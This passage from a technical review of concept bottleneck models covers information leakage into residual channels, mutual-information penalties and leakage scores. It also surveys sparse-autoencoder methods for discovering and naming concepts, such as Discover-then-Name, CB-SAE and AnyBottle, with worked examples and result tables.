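$$L_{\text{decorr}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \Big( \tfrac{1}{b}\, C^\top R \Big)_{ij}^2$$

As printed, the sum omits the entries where i equals j. In this matrix, those entries pair concept 1 with residual unit 1, concept 2 with residual unit 2, and so on. Each residual unit could therefore copy one concept without penalty. If the code also omits these entries, this may partly explain the method's weak results.

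Both methods remove only linear dependence. Suppose a residual unit is 0 for every bird without black wings, and +1 or −1 equally often for birds with them. Its correlation with "black wing" is zero, but its absolute value always matches the concept label. Their mutual information would be positive, because mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues provided a way to reduce mutual information in *CLUB* (2020), whose name stands for "contrastive log-ratio upper bound". Applied to concepts and residual, the bound is

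$$I(C;R) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[\log p(r \mid c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[\log p(r \mid c)\big]$$

Matched pairs take the concepts and the residual from the same image, and mismatched pairs take them from different images. Suppose a yes/no concept is present in half the images and a yes/no residual unit agrees with it in 90% of all images. The first average, over matched pairs, is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = −0.47. In mismatched pairs the two agree half the time, so the second average is 0.5 log₂ 0.9 + 0.5 log₂ 0.1 = −1.74. The bound is the difference, 1.27 bits, which is well above the true mutual information of 0.53 bits. If the unit were independent of the concept, both averages would be −1 and the bound would be zero.

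CBM-AUC's matching test, taken from Deep InfoMax, also compares matched with mismatched pairs, but its training increases the dependence. Reducing the dependence requires an upper bound, because a lower bound can fall while the dependence itself stays high. The true distribution p(r | c) is unknown, so Zabounidis and colleagues train another network to approximate it, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

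### Testing with swapped concepts and residuals

Zabounidis and colleagues separately made three changes to their trained models: replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones, replacing them with those predicted for another random image, and replacing the residual with that of another random image. If the concepts are complete and the residual does not repeat them, using another image's concepts should reduce accuracy to near chance, and using another image's residual should barely reduce it.

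The experiments used four tasks. Two of them, CUB with class-level labels and the OAI knee X-rays, have essentially complete concepts. The third is a version of CUB that keeps the workers' original, noisy labels for each photograph. The fourth is CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the concepts are 20 broader groups of five classes each. Someone who knows only the group can name the class correctly 20% of the time. The table gives accuracy on two of the tasks, averaged over three runs.

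| Task | Model | Unchanged | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | No residual | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| CUB | Unconstrained residual | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| CUB | Cross-correlation penalty | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| CUB | Iterative normalisation | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| CUB | CLUB | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | No residual | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | – |
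| CIFAR-100 | Unconstrained residual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-correlation penalty | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Iterative normalisation | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLUB | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

With an unconstrained residual, giving the head another bird's concepts lowered accuracy on CUB only from 79% to 75%, which suggests that the model relied little on its concepts. Yet giving it the true concepts raised accuracy to 93%. The concepts probably affect the prediction mainly when the residual doesn't clearly favour one class. Most intervention studies insert only true values, and that test would not reveal how little this model relies on its concepts.

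CLUB separated the concepts from the residual best, although its 19% accuracy with random concepts is still far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. On CIFAR-100 it came close to the ideal. If the residual recorded only which of the five classes within a group an image belongs to, a model given random concepts would be right only when the random group happened to be correct, or 5% of the time. CLUB scored 8%. With a random residual, its accuracy was 11%, the same as the model with no residual. In the other three models, nearly all the information came from the residual.

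This separation reduced ordinary accuracy on some tasks. On CUB, accuracy was three points lower with CLUB than with an unconstrained residual. On knee X-rays, CLUB lowered it from 72% to 67%, below the 69% of a model without a residual. But when given the true concepts, the CLUB model reached 94% accuracy on the X-rays, compared with 78% for the unconstrained model.

On the noisy version of CUB, the separation did not help. Even without a residual, inserting the workers' labels lowered accuracy from 47% to 37%. Models with an unconstrained residual made little use of these concepts and reached 76%, compared with 73% for CLUB, which forced the head to use them. These results complicate the suggestion by Furby and colleagues that labels for each image would improve grounding, because CUB has such labels but they are too unreliable to help the head.

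Zabounidis and colleagues also examined whether two dependence measures, correlation and mutual information, predict how well a model does with true concepts. They concluded that mutual information is the better predictor except for small residuals. This holds on CIFAR-100, where mutual information accounted for 79% to 88% of the variation at residual sizes from 8 to 32, while correlation accounted for at most 13%. But on CUB, correlation was the better predictor at five of the seven sizes.

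### Limiting what the concepts retain about the input

Mutual information has another use in models that have no residual. Galliamov and colleagues limit the information that the concept scores C retain about the input X, on the theory that leaked information has to come from there. With Z for the backbone's features and Y for the label, they maximise

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C)$$

The first two terms reward concepts that are well supported by the features and useful for the label, and the last penalises any other information the scores retain. The term I(C;Y) can also reward leakage, because a score that identifies the species is more informative about the label than the concept alone.

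They added this objective to six kinds of CBM. On CUB, it raised the accuracy of an independently trained model with rounded scores from 64.4% to 69.1%, and that of a jointly trained model with unrounded scores from 70.8% to about 72.7%. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points and sometimes fell. The objective more than halved the oracle impurity score of the jointly trained model on CUB, but reduced it by less than a fifth when the researchers removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species. It therefore helped less when the labelled concepts were incomplete, which is when a residual would be most useful.

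The explanation for these gains is also uncertain. Galliamov and colleagues found that ordinary CBMs retained less information about the input than CBMs trained to limit that information. They suggest that ordinary CBMs discard both useful and irrelevant information. If so, the gains come from keeping more of the useful information, not from reducing the total amount retained.

### Measuring leakage in bits

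Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two scores to replace the oracle impurity score. Their concepts-task leakage score compares what a predicted concept ĉ reveals about the label with what the true concept c reveals:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

H(y) is the entropy of the label, meaning the uncertainty about it before anything else is known. In the earlier example of two black-winged species with scores of 0.90 and 0.95, the leakage score is 1, its maximum. A companion score measures how much more information the predicted concepts contain about one another than the true ones do.

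This kind of leakage can occur even when a model's accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on artificial images of coloured shapes, weighting the concept loss ten times less in one than in the other. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When all the concepts were set to their true values, label accuracy stayed at 100% for the model with the stronger concept loss but fell to about 33% for the other, which also had clearly higher leakage scores.

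Across eight test settings, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the accuracy lost under full correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. On CUB it was 0.72, compared with 0.44 for the oracle impurity score. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when concepts were removed, and in 7 of 9 when the head was too simple for the task.

The new score examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of concepts reveals. Makonnen and colleagues measure the whole set together, as the information the predicted concepts add about the label once the true ones are known:

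$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing their average errors on a logarithmic scale. In synthetic data where they controlled the leakage, the estimates mostly fell as they reduced it. The estimates also depended heavily on the classifier: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the steadiest ones, while random forests often gave negative values, which are impossible for mutual information.

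If the same formula included a residual channel, a useful residual would score high, since it is meant to add information about the label that the concepts lack. The amount of leakage therefore cannot show whether the leakage is harmful.

### The argument that some leakage is benign

Espinosa Zarlenga builds his defence of leakage on this point. If the labelled concepts are incomplete, a model can be accurate only if other information reaches the head. He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the residual part R supplies what the true concepts lack:

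$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

Localisation means that the information about each concept that matters for the label sits in the part of the representation that an intervention changes.

To encourage both, he adds a loss to the usual joint training. It measures the label error after the true values have replaced all the concept predictions:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big) \big]$$

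Here g(x | C := c) is the concept layer after that replacement, including any residual units. If the head is flexible enough and corrections leave the residual intact, the lowest possible value of this loss is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

Training cannot change H(Y | C), so minimising the loss maximises the information about Y that the residual adds to the concepts. This proves sufficiency but not localisation. For localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. Reading a concept from the unit that already holds its true value should be simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

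His main test uses CUB with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units. Correcting concepts improved this model's accuracy substantially with the extra loss, but not without it. With the loss and corrections, the model became more accurate than an independent CBM with all its concepts corrected. The concept AUC with the loss was 93.7%, close to the independent model's 93.9%.

He also compared the five concepts that each head weights most heavily for a species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of the five with an independent CBM. Two independent CBMs trained from different starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with an independent CBM. The important concepts therefore kept large weights, but 500 units with small weights can still outweigh five with large ones. The size of a weight on an unconstrained unit is also arbitrary, since doubling the unit's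 output and halving its weight gives the same prediction.

In another experiment, he trained a network without a concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its units with the true concepts during training. The network learned to respond to corrections, and those units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. The method doesn't reduce labelling, because overwriting requires the true concepts for every training image.

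Zabounidis and colleagues also gave their head the true concepts throughout training, so it learned from essentially the same loss. On CIFAR-100, true concepts raised the accuracy of their unconstrained model from 60% to 72%, but random ones lowered it by only one point. Espinosa Zarlenga's curves come from true values alone, so his models could show the same pattern.

Parisini and colleagues also argue that a model can respond well to corrections despite leakage, although a poor response is a sure sign of it. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single score, can respond well even when leakage is severe. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. If the cancer has spread, the treatment depends on facts that no biopsy concept describes. If the model encodes those facts in its concept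 scores, a doctor cannot check its reasoning or correct a concept safely. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model if nobody can label the missing concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage also explains only part of such a task, and is far less accurate. He accepts that leakage can make corrections less reliable on images unlike the training data and can help a model exploit accidental correlations, but he treats these as general problems of neural networks and does not address them. His experiments support a narrower claim than his title, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, suggests. Leaky models can be accurate and respond to true corrections, but a user still cannot see how much of a particular prediction came from unnamed information, which the doctor in the biopsy example needs to know.

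### Letting a correction change the residual

Full independence between the concepts and the residual is not always desirable. If most birds with a pale eye ring also have black wings, a residual unit that detects the ring will be correlated with "black wing", so making it independent would remove real information. Marcou and colleagues keep the dependence and use it to update the residual when someone corrects a concept.

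Their Residual Stochastic CBM extends the stochastic CBM, which treats the concept logits as draws from a joint Gaussian distribution. It adds the residual logits to that distribution. For each image, the network outputs a mean for every logit and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the logits vary together. After a user sets the concept logits to z_c, the residual logits have the mean and covariance

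$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}(z_c - \mu_c), \qquad \Sigma_{rr} - \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cr}$$

Suppose a concept has a mean of 0, a residual unit has a mean of 0.5, both have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. When a user confirms that the concept is present, the model sets the concept's logit to 2. The residual mean becomes 0.5 + 0.6 × (2 − 0) = 1.7, and its variance falls to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Converted to probabilities, the centre of the residual's distribution moves from 0.62 to 0.85. If the covariance were zero, the residual's mean and variance would stay the same.

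A corrected concept is set to the 95th percentile of its predicted probabilities on the training data if it is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. The model then draws 0 or 1 for each residual unit and passes these values to a linear head along with the corrected concepts. Training includes Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, computed after the residual is updated.

The update is an estimate based on which features usually occur together. If the residual had correctly detected an eye ring on an unusual bird without black wings, correcting the wing score downwards could push the residual towards "no ring".

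Marcou and colleagues tested the model with 20 residual units on two tasks with incomplete sets of concepts. For CUB, they used 22 of the 112 concepts. For AwA2, which has 50 kinds of animal, they used nine of the 85, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". The table gives accuracy before any correction.

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CBM with rounded scores | 47.9% | 68.2% |
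| Stochastic CBM | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual Stochastic CBM without the extra loss | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Residual Stochastic CBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear head given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The residual recovered about 19 points on birds and 23 on animals compared with the stochastic CBM. The model with the residual also beat the ordinary network on birds, but this is less impressive because Marcou and colleagues limited that network's last hidden layer to 42 units to match their own model.

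With all 22 concepts corrected, the new model identified more than 90% of the birds. A linear head given the same true concepts did worse, so the residual was still adding useful information. The new model also did better than the concept embedding model when only a few concepts were corrected, which is more realistic for a busy user.

It is less clear how much the update itself contributes, because the experiments include no version without it. When Marcou and colleagues increased the residual to 500 units and left out the extra loss, correcting concepts hardly changed accuracy, even with the update active. With the extra loss, the model responded to corrections about as well as it had with 20 units. The loss therefore seems to account for most of the model's response to corrections when the residual is large.

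Marcou and colleagues suggest a possible reason. A concept and a residual unit can rise and fall together across images because the network predicts similar means for both, but the update uses only the covariance predicted within a single image, which may be close to zero. The covariance matrix also grows from 903 distinct entries with 20 residual units on the bird task to 136,503 with 500. The researchers plotted the links between residual units and concepts for two animal photographs. These links differed between units and between photographs, and the researchers left the question of what the units represent to future work.

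## Concept bottlenecks built from sparse autoencoders

The residual units in the last section are trained on one task, and nobody knows what they represent. Another group of methods looks for nameable concepts in the features of a large pretrained network, which already contain most of what a classifier needs. Nobody labels the images, and a language model or a network called CLIP supplies the concept names, so the hard part is checking whether each name fits.

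CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them on captioned pictures from the web so that the lists for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. Cosine similarity, which measures this, is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For example, if the lists had only two numbers, a photograph at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96 to "black wing" at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 to "red wing" at (1, 0). CLIP can therefore score any phrase against any photograph without labels for that phrase.

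### Concept names written by a language model

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used these scores in place of human labels. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then deleted phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of a class name or another concept, and concepts that CLIP barely detected in the training images.

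A single linear layer turns the backbone's features into one score per remaining concept. Let $q_i$ list unit i's scores for all the training images and $P_i$ list CLIP's scores for concept i, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training maximises their similarity after cubing every entry:

$$\text{sim}_i = \frac{q_i^3 \cdot P_i^3}{\|q_i^3\|\,\|P_i^3\|}$$

An image two standard deviations above average has a cubed score of 8, compared with 1 for an image one standard deviation above, so the result depends mainly on the images that CLIP matches most strongly with the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues dropped any unit whose similarity stayed below 0.45 on validation images, then fitted a linear task head with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

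On CUB, the model had 211 concepts and 74.3% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, it had 4,505 concepts and 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1%. CLIP produced about 1.2 million image-concept scores for the CUB training photographs, nearly as many as the 1.32 million labels that the original CBM needed. But the units learn whatever CLIP's scores reflect, so if CLIP gives "black wing" a high score for any picture of a crow, the unit can still learn to detect the species instead of the wing colour.

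### Why a name chosen in advance may not fit

GPT-3 writes its list without any information about what the backbone can detect. Some of its concepts are not visible at all. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that language models had suggested "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for photographs of skin lesions. (They are a different group from the one that built LCBM.)

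A unit with such a name can still help the classifier, because its score correlates with something in the picture. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) shows a car photograph for which the label-free model's main concepts included "chauffeur", "wealthy person" and "wedding". The model predicts from the concept scores, but a user cannot check those concepts against the photograph. Earlier researchers replaced the concepts with random words and got similar accuracy. With enough units, a linear head can recover the backbone's features from almost any set of scores, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with their 100 meaningless concepts.

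### How a sparse autoencoder finds units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without a predefined list of names. The autoencoder in SENN compressed an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructed its pixels from them. An SAE instead takes a pretrained network's features as input and usually expands them into a much longer list, but allows only a few entries to be active at once.

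This design addresses a common problem with ordinary network units, which often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in feature space, which is a particular combination of units. The SAE tries to recover those directions. For features a, it computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E (a - b) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D h + b$$

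The encoder $W_E$ produces the long code h, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each column of the decoder $W_D$ is a direction with as many numbers as the features, and together these columns form a dictionary. The SAE rebuilds the features by multiplying each direction by its unit's activation and adding the results. The training loss is

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second sums the activations, so it favours codes with few active units. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, like the k-winners-take-all rule in CBM-AUC.

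Suppose the features are (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the features exactly from (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations of 1.2 and 1.6 and a penalty of 2.8. It can also use (0.6, 0.8) alone, with an activation of 2 and a penalty of 2. Training favours the single unit because its penalty is lower. If that direction corresponds to "striped", the unit has a simple meaning, but the loss would also favour a single unit for any other frequent combination.

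### Naming the units afterwards

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's features for about three million web images, and named the units only after training. Each unit's dictionary direction has the same number of dimensions as a CLIP text embedding, so they compared it with the embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words and named the unit after the word with the highest cosine similarity. They then used the named units as the concept layer for several tasks, training only a sparse linear head for each.

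With a vision-transformer version of CLIP, this model reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 55.1% on Places365, a set of scene photographs. A linear classifier on CLIP's raw features reached 80.2% and 55.1%, and a label-free CBM reached 75.4% and 50.6%.

Rao and colleagues checked the names by showing people the images that activated a unit most strongly and asking whether the images had something in common and whether the name described it. SAE units did better than CLIP's own units on both questions. The answers also depended on how close the unit's direction was to its word, and units with a poor match often had no consistent meaning. On a dataset with human attribute labels, the named units scored 18.3 on a measure of overlap with the true attributes, below CLIP's 22.0 when it was given the attribute names directly.

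A unit can also have a clear meaning that no word in the vocabulary describes well. Two units were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers removed that word from the vocabulary, the names changed to "prague" and "lisbon", cities with famous bridges of those kinds. A user who saw "lisbon" in an explanation would reasonably conclude that the model had recognised the city rather than a suspension bridge.

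Rao and colleagues used the Waterbirds dataset to test whether the concept names were good enough to act on. In the training set, every land bird appears on land and every water bird on water, but the test set doesn't follow this pattern. When the researchers kept only the concepts whose names referred to birds, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and for water birds on land it rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. The names therefore separated bird evidence from background evidence reasonably well. But accuracy was still about 20 points higher for water birds on water, at 91.4%, so some of the bird-named units probably still responded to the background.

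### Choosing a few concepts for each image

Even a model with well-named concepts is hard to interpret if thousands of them contribute to each prediction. In a label-free CBM, the head uses few concepts for any one class, but almost every concept affects some class. Schrodi and colleagues counted an average of 4,238 active concepts per ImageNet image.

The unsupervised CBM finds its concept directions by non-negative matrix factorisation, which is closely related to the SAE and splits the features into a dictionary and a table of non-negative weights. A concept's score is the cosine similarity between an image's features and that concept's direction. The model subtracts a learned offset from each score and passes only the k highest to a linear head, so different images can use different concepts. On ImageNet, it used 42 of its 3,000 concepts per image and was 79.3% accurate, compared with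 78.1% for a label-free CBM and 80.9% for the original network. On CUB, it used about a third of its concepts per image and was 75.0% accurate, compared with 74.4% for the label-free CBM and 76.7% for the original network.

Keeping few concepts also limited leakage. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced the discovered directions with random ones, accuracy remained fairly high with many active but fell quickly as they reduced k, whereas it stayed high with the discovered directions. They also checked grounding in one example by removing a saw blade from a photograph, which lowered the saw-blade concept's score from about 0.5 to 0.25.

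The method produces directions without names, and users see the image crops that best match each concept. Schrodi and colleagues tried using the multimodal model GPT-4o to label the concepts automatically. Many of its descriptions were good, but it did poorly on concepts that were abstract or did not correspond to an object, so the researchers corrected or rewrote descriptions by hand. In a user study, participants strongly preferred the method's explanations to those of a label-free CBM. This is evidence that the explanations are readable, but people can prefer an explanation without knowing whether the scores depend on the parts of the image it shows.

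### Joining discovered and requested concepts

The discovery methods cannot guarantee a unit for a concept that a user needs. CBM-AUC handled this by using labelled and unlabelled units side by side, but people had to supply the labels. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduces CB-SAE, which works without human concept labels. It keeps the useful units of a trained SAE and adds units for requested concepts that the SAE lacks.

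Unlike the other models here, CB-SAE has no task head. It reconstructs a vision encoder's features for another model to use. The main experiments use LLaVA, which answers questions about images, and others use UnCLIP, which generates images.

Kulkarni and colleagues first examined an ordinary SAE with 65,536 units, trained on CLIP features of ImageNet pictures. They gave each unit two scores:

- **Interpretability.** A program called CLIP-Dissect compares a unit's activations across many images with CLIP's scores for every concept on a list. The best-matching concept becomes the unit's name, and the strength of the match is its interpretability score.
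- **Steerability.** The researchers give LLaVA a blank white image, set one unit to a high value and ask for a one-word description. The score is the similarity in meaning between the answer and the unit's name.

18.8% of the units were above average on both scores, and 36.3% were below average on both. The two properties are nearly unrelated. Since 38.7% of units were above average in interpretability and 43.9% in steerability, about 17% would be above average on both by chance. The share of SAE units that counted as good on both rose to 29.1% when the steerability threshold was the average for CLIP's own units.

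The SAE also lacked many concepts. CLIP-Dissect assigned at least one unit to 96.3% of the 1,197 concepts in Broden, a standard list of visual concepts, but to only 72.8% of 4,729 concepts written for the ImageNet classes and 28.0% of 20,000 common English words. A concept counts as covered if any unit receives its name, even when the name fits poorly, because CLIP-Dissect gives every unit the best available name. A concept can also look absent because a near-synonym matched its unit slightly better.

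#### Pruning and training

CB-SAE adds the two scores for each unit, keeps the 30,000 units with the highest totals and deletes the other 35,536. The weights of the remaining units stay frozen. The user supplies a list of concepts, and CB-SAE adds a new unit for each one that no remaining unit covers. In the LLaVA experiment, this added about 2,170 units.

With v for the original features and z′ for the activations of the remaining units, the new concept scores and the rebuilt features are

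$$c = E_{cb}(v - b), \qquad \hat{v}' = D'_{sae}\, z' + b + D_{cb}\,\sigma(c)$$

The function σ keeps the five highest concept scores and sets the others to zero. It applies only to the scores passed to the decoder, so a user can still see an image's score for every requested concept, although only five contribute to its reconstructed features.

Training alternates between three losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between v and v̂′, and it updates both new matrices, so the new units help make up for the deleted ones. The interpretability loss updates only the encoder $E_{cb}$, using the cubed similarity from label-free CBMs to make each new score follow CLIP's score for the requested concept.

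The steerability loss updates only the decoder $D_{cb}$. It passes the rebuilt features back through the concept encoder and compares the result with the same CLIP scores:

$$\hat{c} = E_{cb}(\hat{v}' - b)$$

If "mansion" has a high CLIP score for an image, the rebuilt features should also make the "mansion" unit respond. This loss encourages each decoder direction to add its own concept to the features. Without it, steerability was 2.9% lower.

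#### Where the improvement comes from

CB-SAE raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% compared with the original SAE, averaged over two versions of LLaVA and UnCLIP. The interpretability average includes a further measure of how similar the images that activate a unit are. The table breaks down the results for the main LLaVA model. This version of the steering test sets all units except the chosen one to zero.

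| Units | Number | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 65,536 | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted | 35,536 | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept | 30,000 | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added for requested concepts | about 2,170 | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Whole CB-SAE | 32,169 | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from deleting low-scoring units. Pruning alone raises average interpretability from 0.154 to 0.238, while the new units add only another 0.006 and slightly lower average steerability. Since the procedure deletes units according to these two scores, the averages of the remaining units were bound to rise.

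Scored separately, the new units match their names more closely than the kept units do, and steer LLaVA better than the average unit in the original SAE. Some still steer it wrongly. A unit for "mansion" made LLaVA answer "mansion", but one for "canine" made it answer "computer". A version with no SAE units, in which every requested concept had its own unit, had an interpretability of 0.308 and a steerability of 0.238. A user who cares only about a fixed list of concepts might therefore choose that simpler model, though it lacks the unrequested concepts that the SAE units add.

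Pruning did little damage to the features. When CLIP classified ImageNet pictures from the rebuilt features, its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 74.1% for the original SAE. The deleted units had contributed to reconstruction, though. In Kulkarni and colleagues' measurements, removing a unit with two low scores harmed reconstruction about four times as much, on average, as removing one with two high scores, although they describe the units with two low scores as largely inactive. The SAE therefore stored much of its information in units that are hard to name. The new units, or redundancy among the remaining ones, must have made up for most of the loss.

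No person checked the names. Names for the discovered units came from CLIP-Dissect, names for the requested units came from the user's list, and both were evaluated with a larger CLIP model than the one used in training. The improvement also appeared with six other image-text models as evaluators, so it is probably not due to a quirk of one model. However, all these models learn from images paired with text and may share errors. The steering test is more independent because the answer comes from LLaVA's language model, but steerability also depends on the model that receives the features. For 1,329 concepts that had a new unit in both the LLaVA and UnCLIP versions, the correlation between the two steerability scores was only 0.06.

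The experiments turn concepts on but don't test whether a user can turn one off. If a user sets "canine" to zero, the frozen units for snouts, fur or particular breeds could still carry information about it, as a residual channel could. Adding a concept only when no existing unit has its name reduces duplicate names, but it doesn't make the new units independent of the old ones.

### Adding concepts where the bottleneck fails

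CB-SAE keeps 30,000 discovered units because it has to preserve features for many possible uses. A model for one task can work with far fewer. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with no concepts and adds them one at a time until the bottleneck predicts about as well as a black-box teacher, a small neural network trained on the same backbone features.

For images, the candidates come from an SAE with 8,192 units that responds to separate patches of the picture. In each round, AnyBottle fits the teacher's outputs as closely as it can with a linear combination of the concepts chosen so far. The part left over is the residual R. The method then takes the images with the largest residuals and looks for patches that affect the teacher's prediction but not the bottleneck's. Units that are active on those patches become candidates, and each gets the score

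$$s_j = \frac{\|c_j^\top R\|}{\|c_j\|}$$

where $c_j$ lists the unit's activations on all the images. Suppose the bottleneck's output for "chainsaw" is 1 too low on the first two of four images and correct on the others, so the residual is (1, 1, 0, 0). A unit that is active on exactly those two images scores 2/√2 = 1.41. A unit active on the first and third scores 1/√2 = 0.71, so the method adds the other one. In one experiment, the eleventh round added a toothed-chain concept in this way, which improved recognition of chainsaws.

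After selection, the head trains on the true labels using only the first few concepts, and the number of concepts varies randomly from step to step. The trained head can then stop after fewer concepts on easy images. It needed only two concepts to exceed 90% confidence on one photograph of a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95% on a photograph of a polar bear.

The table gives the number of concepts kept and the difference in balanced accuracy from the teacher, in percentage points. Balanced accuracy counts every class equally.

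| Task | Concepts | Difference from teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Ten easy ImageNet classes | 34 | +0.3 |
| Ten dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| 15 kinds of machine | 110 | +0.3 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 |
| Seven kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 |
| News topics (text) | 94 | −0.2 |
| Sentence roles in medical abstracts (text) | 100 | 0.0 |

On the two text tasks, this corresponds to accuracies of 90.4% for news and 76.0% for medical abstracts. A linear classifier that could use the whole SAE dictionary reached 90.4% and 73.6%, with more than 25,000 active units on each task.

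These small differences from the teacher do not show that the method selected the right concepts. When Stammer and colleagues added units at random, the flower model needed 231 concepts instead of 166 but still finished 1.0 point above the teacher. Averaged over the six image tasks, random selection used 231 concepts and finished 2.1 points below the teacher, while the full method used 145 and finished 0.4 below. The full method's concepts were also more consistent, meaning that the patches activating each one looked more alike. The main benefit of the full method's selection is therefore a shorter and more readable list of concepts.

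The results also depend on the teacher and the SAE. For skin lesions, an SAE trained only on general web images left the bottleneck 12.4 points below the teacher. Fine-tuning the SAE on the task, so that the teacher gave similar outputs for original and reconstructed features, reduced the gap to 2.2 points. On the medical abstracts, a teacher with about 28% accuracy led to a bottleneck with 44%, although a linear classifier on all the SAE units reached 71%. If a teacher relies on a shortcut, the method will search for concepts that reproduce it.

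A shorter list makes it practical to use a more demanding naming method. Stammer and colleagues used MAIA, an automated agent that can generate and edit images to test what makes a unit respond. To decide whether a unit detects red objects or round ones, for example, it can change an object's colour and measure the activation again. Such tests give stronger evidence than the similarity between a direction and a word. MAIA still named one unit "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the images that activated it seem to show chainsaw handles. The experiments did not require a person to check the names, but Stammer and colleagues recommend that someone check them before using such a model for important decisions.

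All these models except the text version of AnyBottle and the unsupervised CBM depend on CLIP or a similar network at some stage. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) convert a frozen image classifier into a CBM without CLIP or concept labels, and derive the linear head without supervision. They applied the method to more than 40 classifiers and report higher accuracy than CBMs that use CLIP.

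### When a unit does not match its name

If a unit responds to chainsaw handles but is named "fuel nozzle", a designer can rename the unit or train a new one to match the name. The mechanistic CBM (M-CBM) of De Santis, Tong and colleagues takes the second approach. They treat a unit's name as a hypothesis, so they use the SAE to suggest concepts but do not use its units as the concept layer.

For each SAE unit, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate the unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not. It proposes a concept name, which cannot be a class name. It then marks whether the concept is present in each of about 1,000 other images, arranged 25 to a grid, with the unit's most strongly activating images as a reference. These labels train a new concept layer, as human labels do in an ordinary CBM.

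The procedure produced 278 concepts for CUB and 2,648 for ImageNet. Naming and labelling cost about 16 US cents per concept, or roughly $45 for CUB and $420 for ImageNet. CUB needed at most about 278,000 labels, far fewer than the original CBM used, because the SAE had already picked out the most informative images for each concept.

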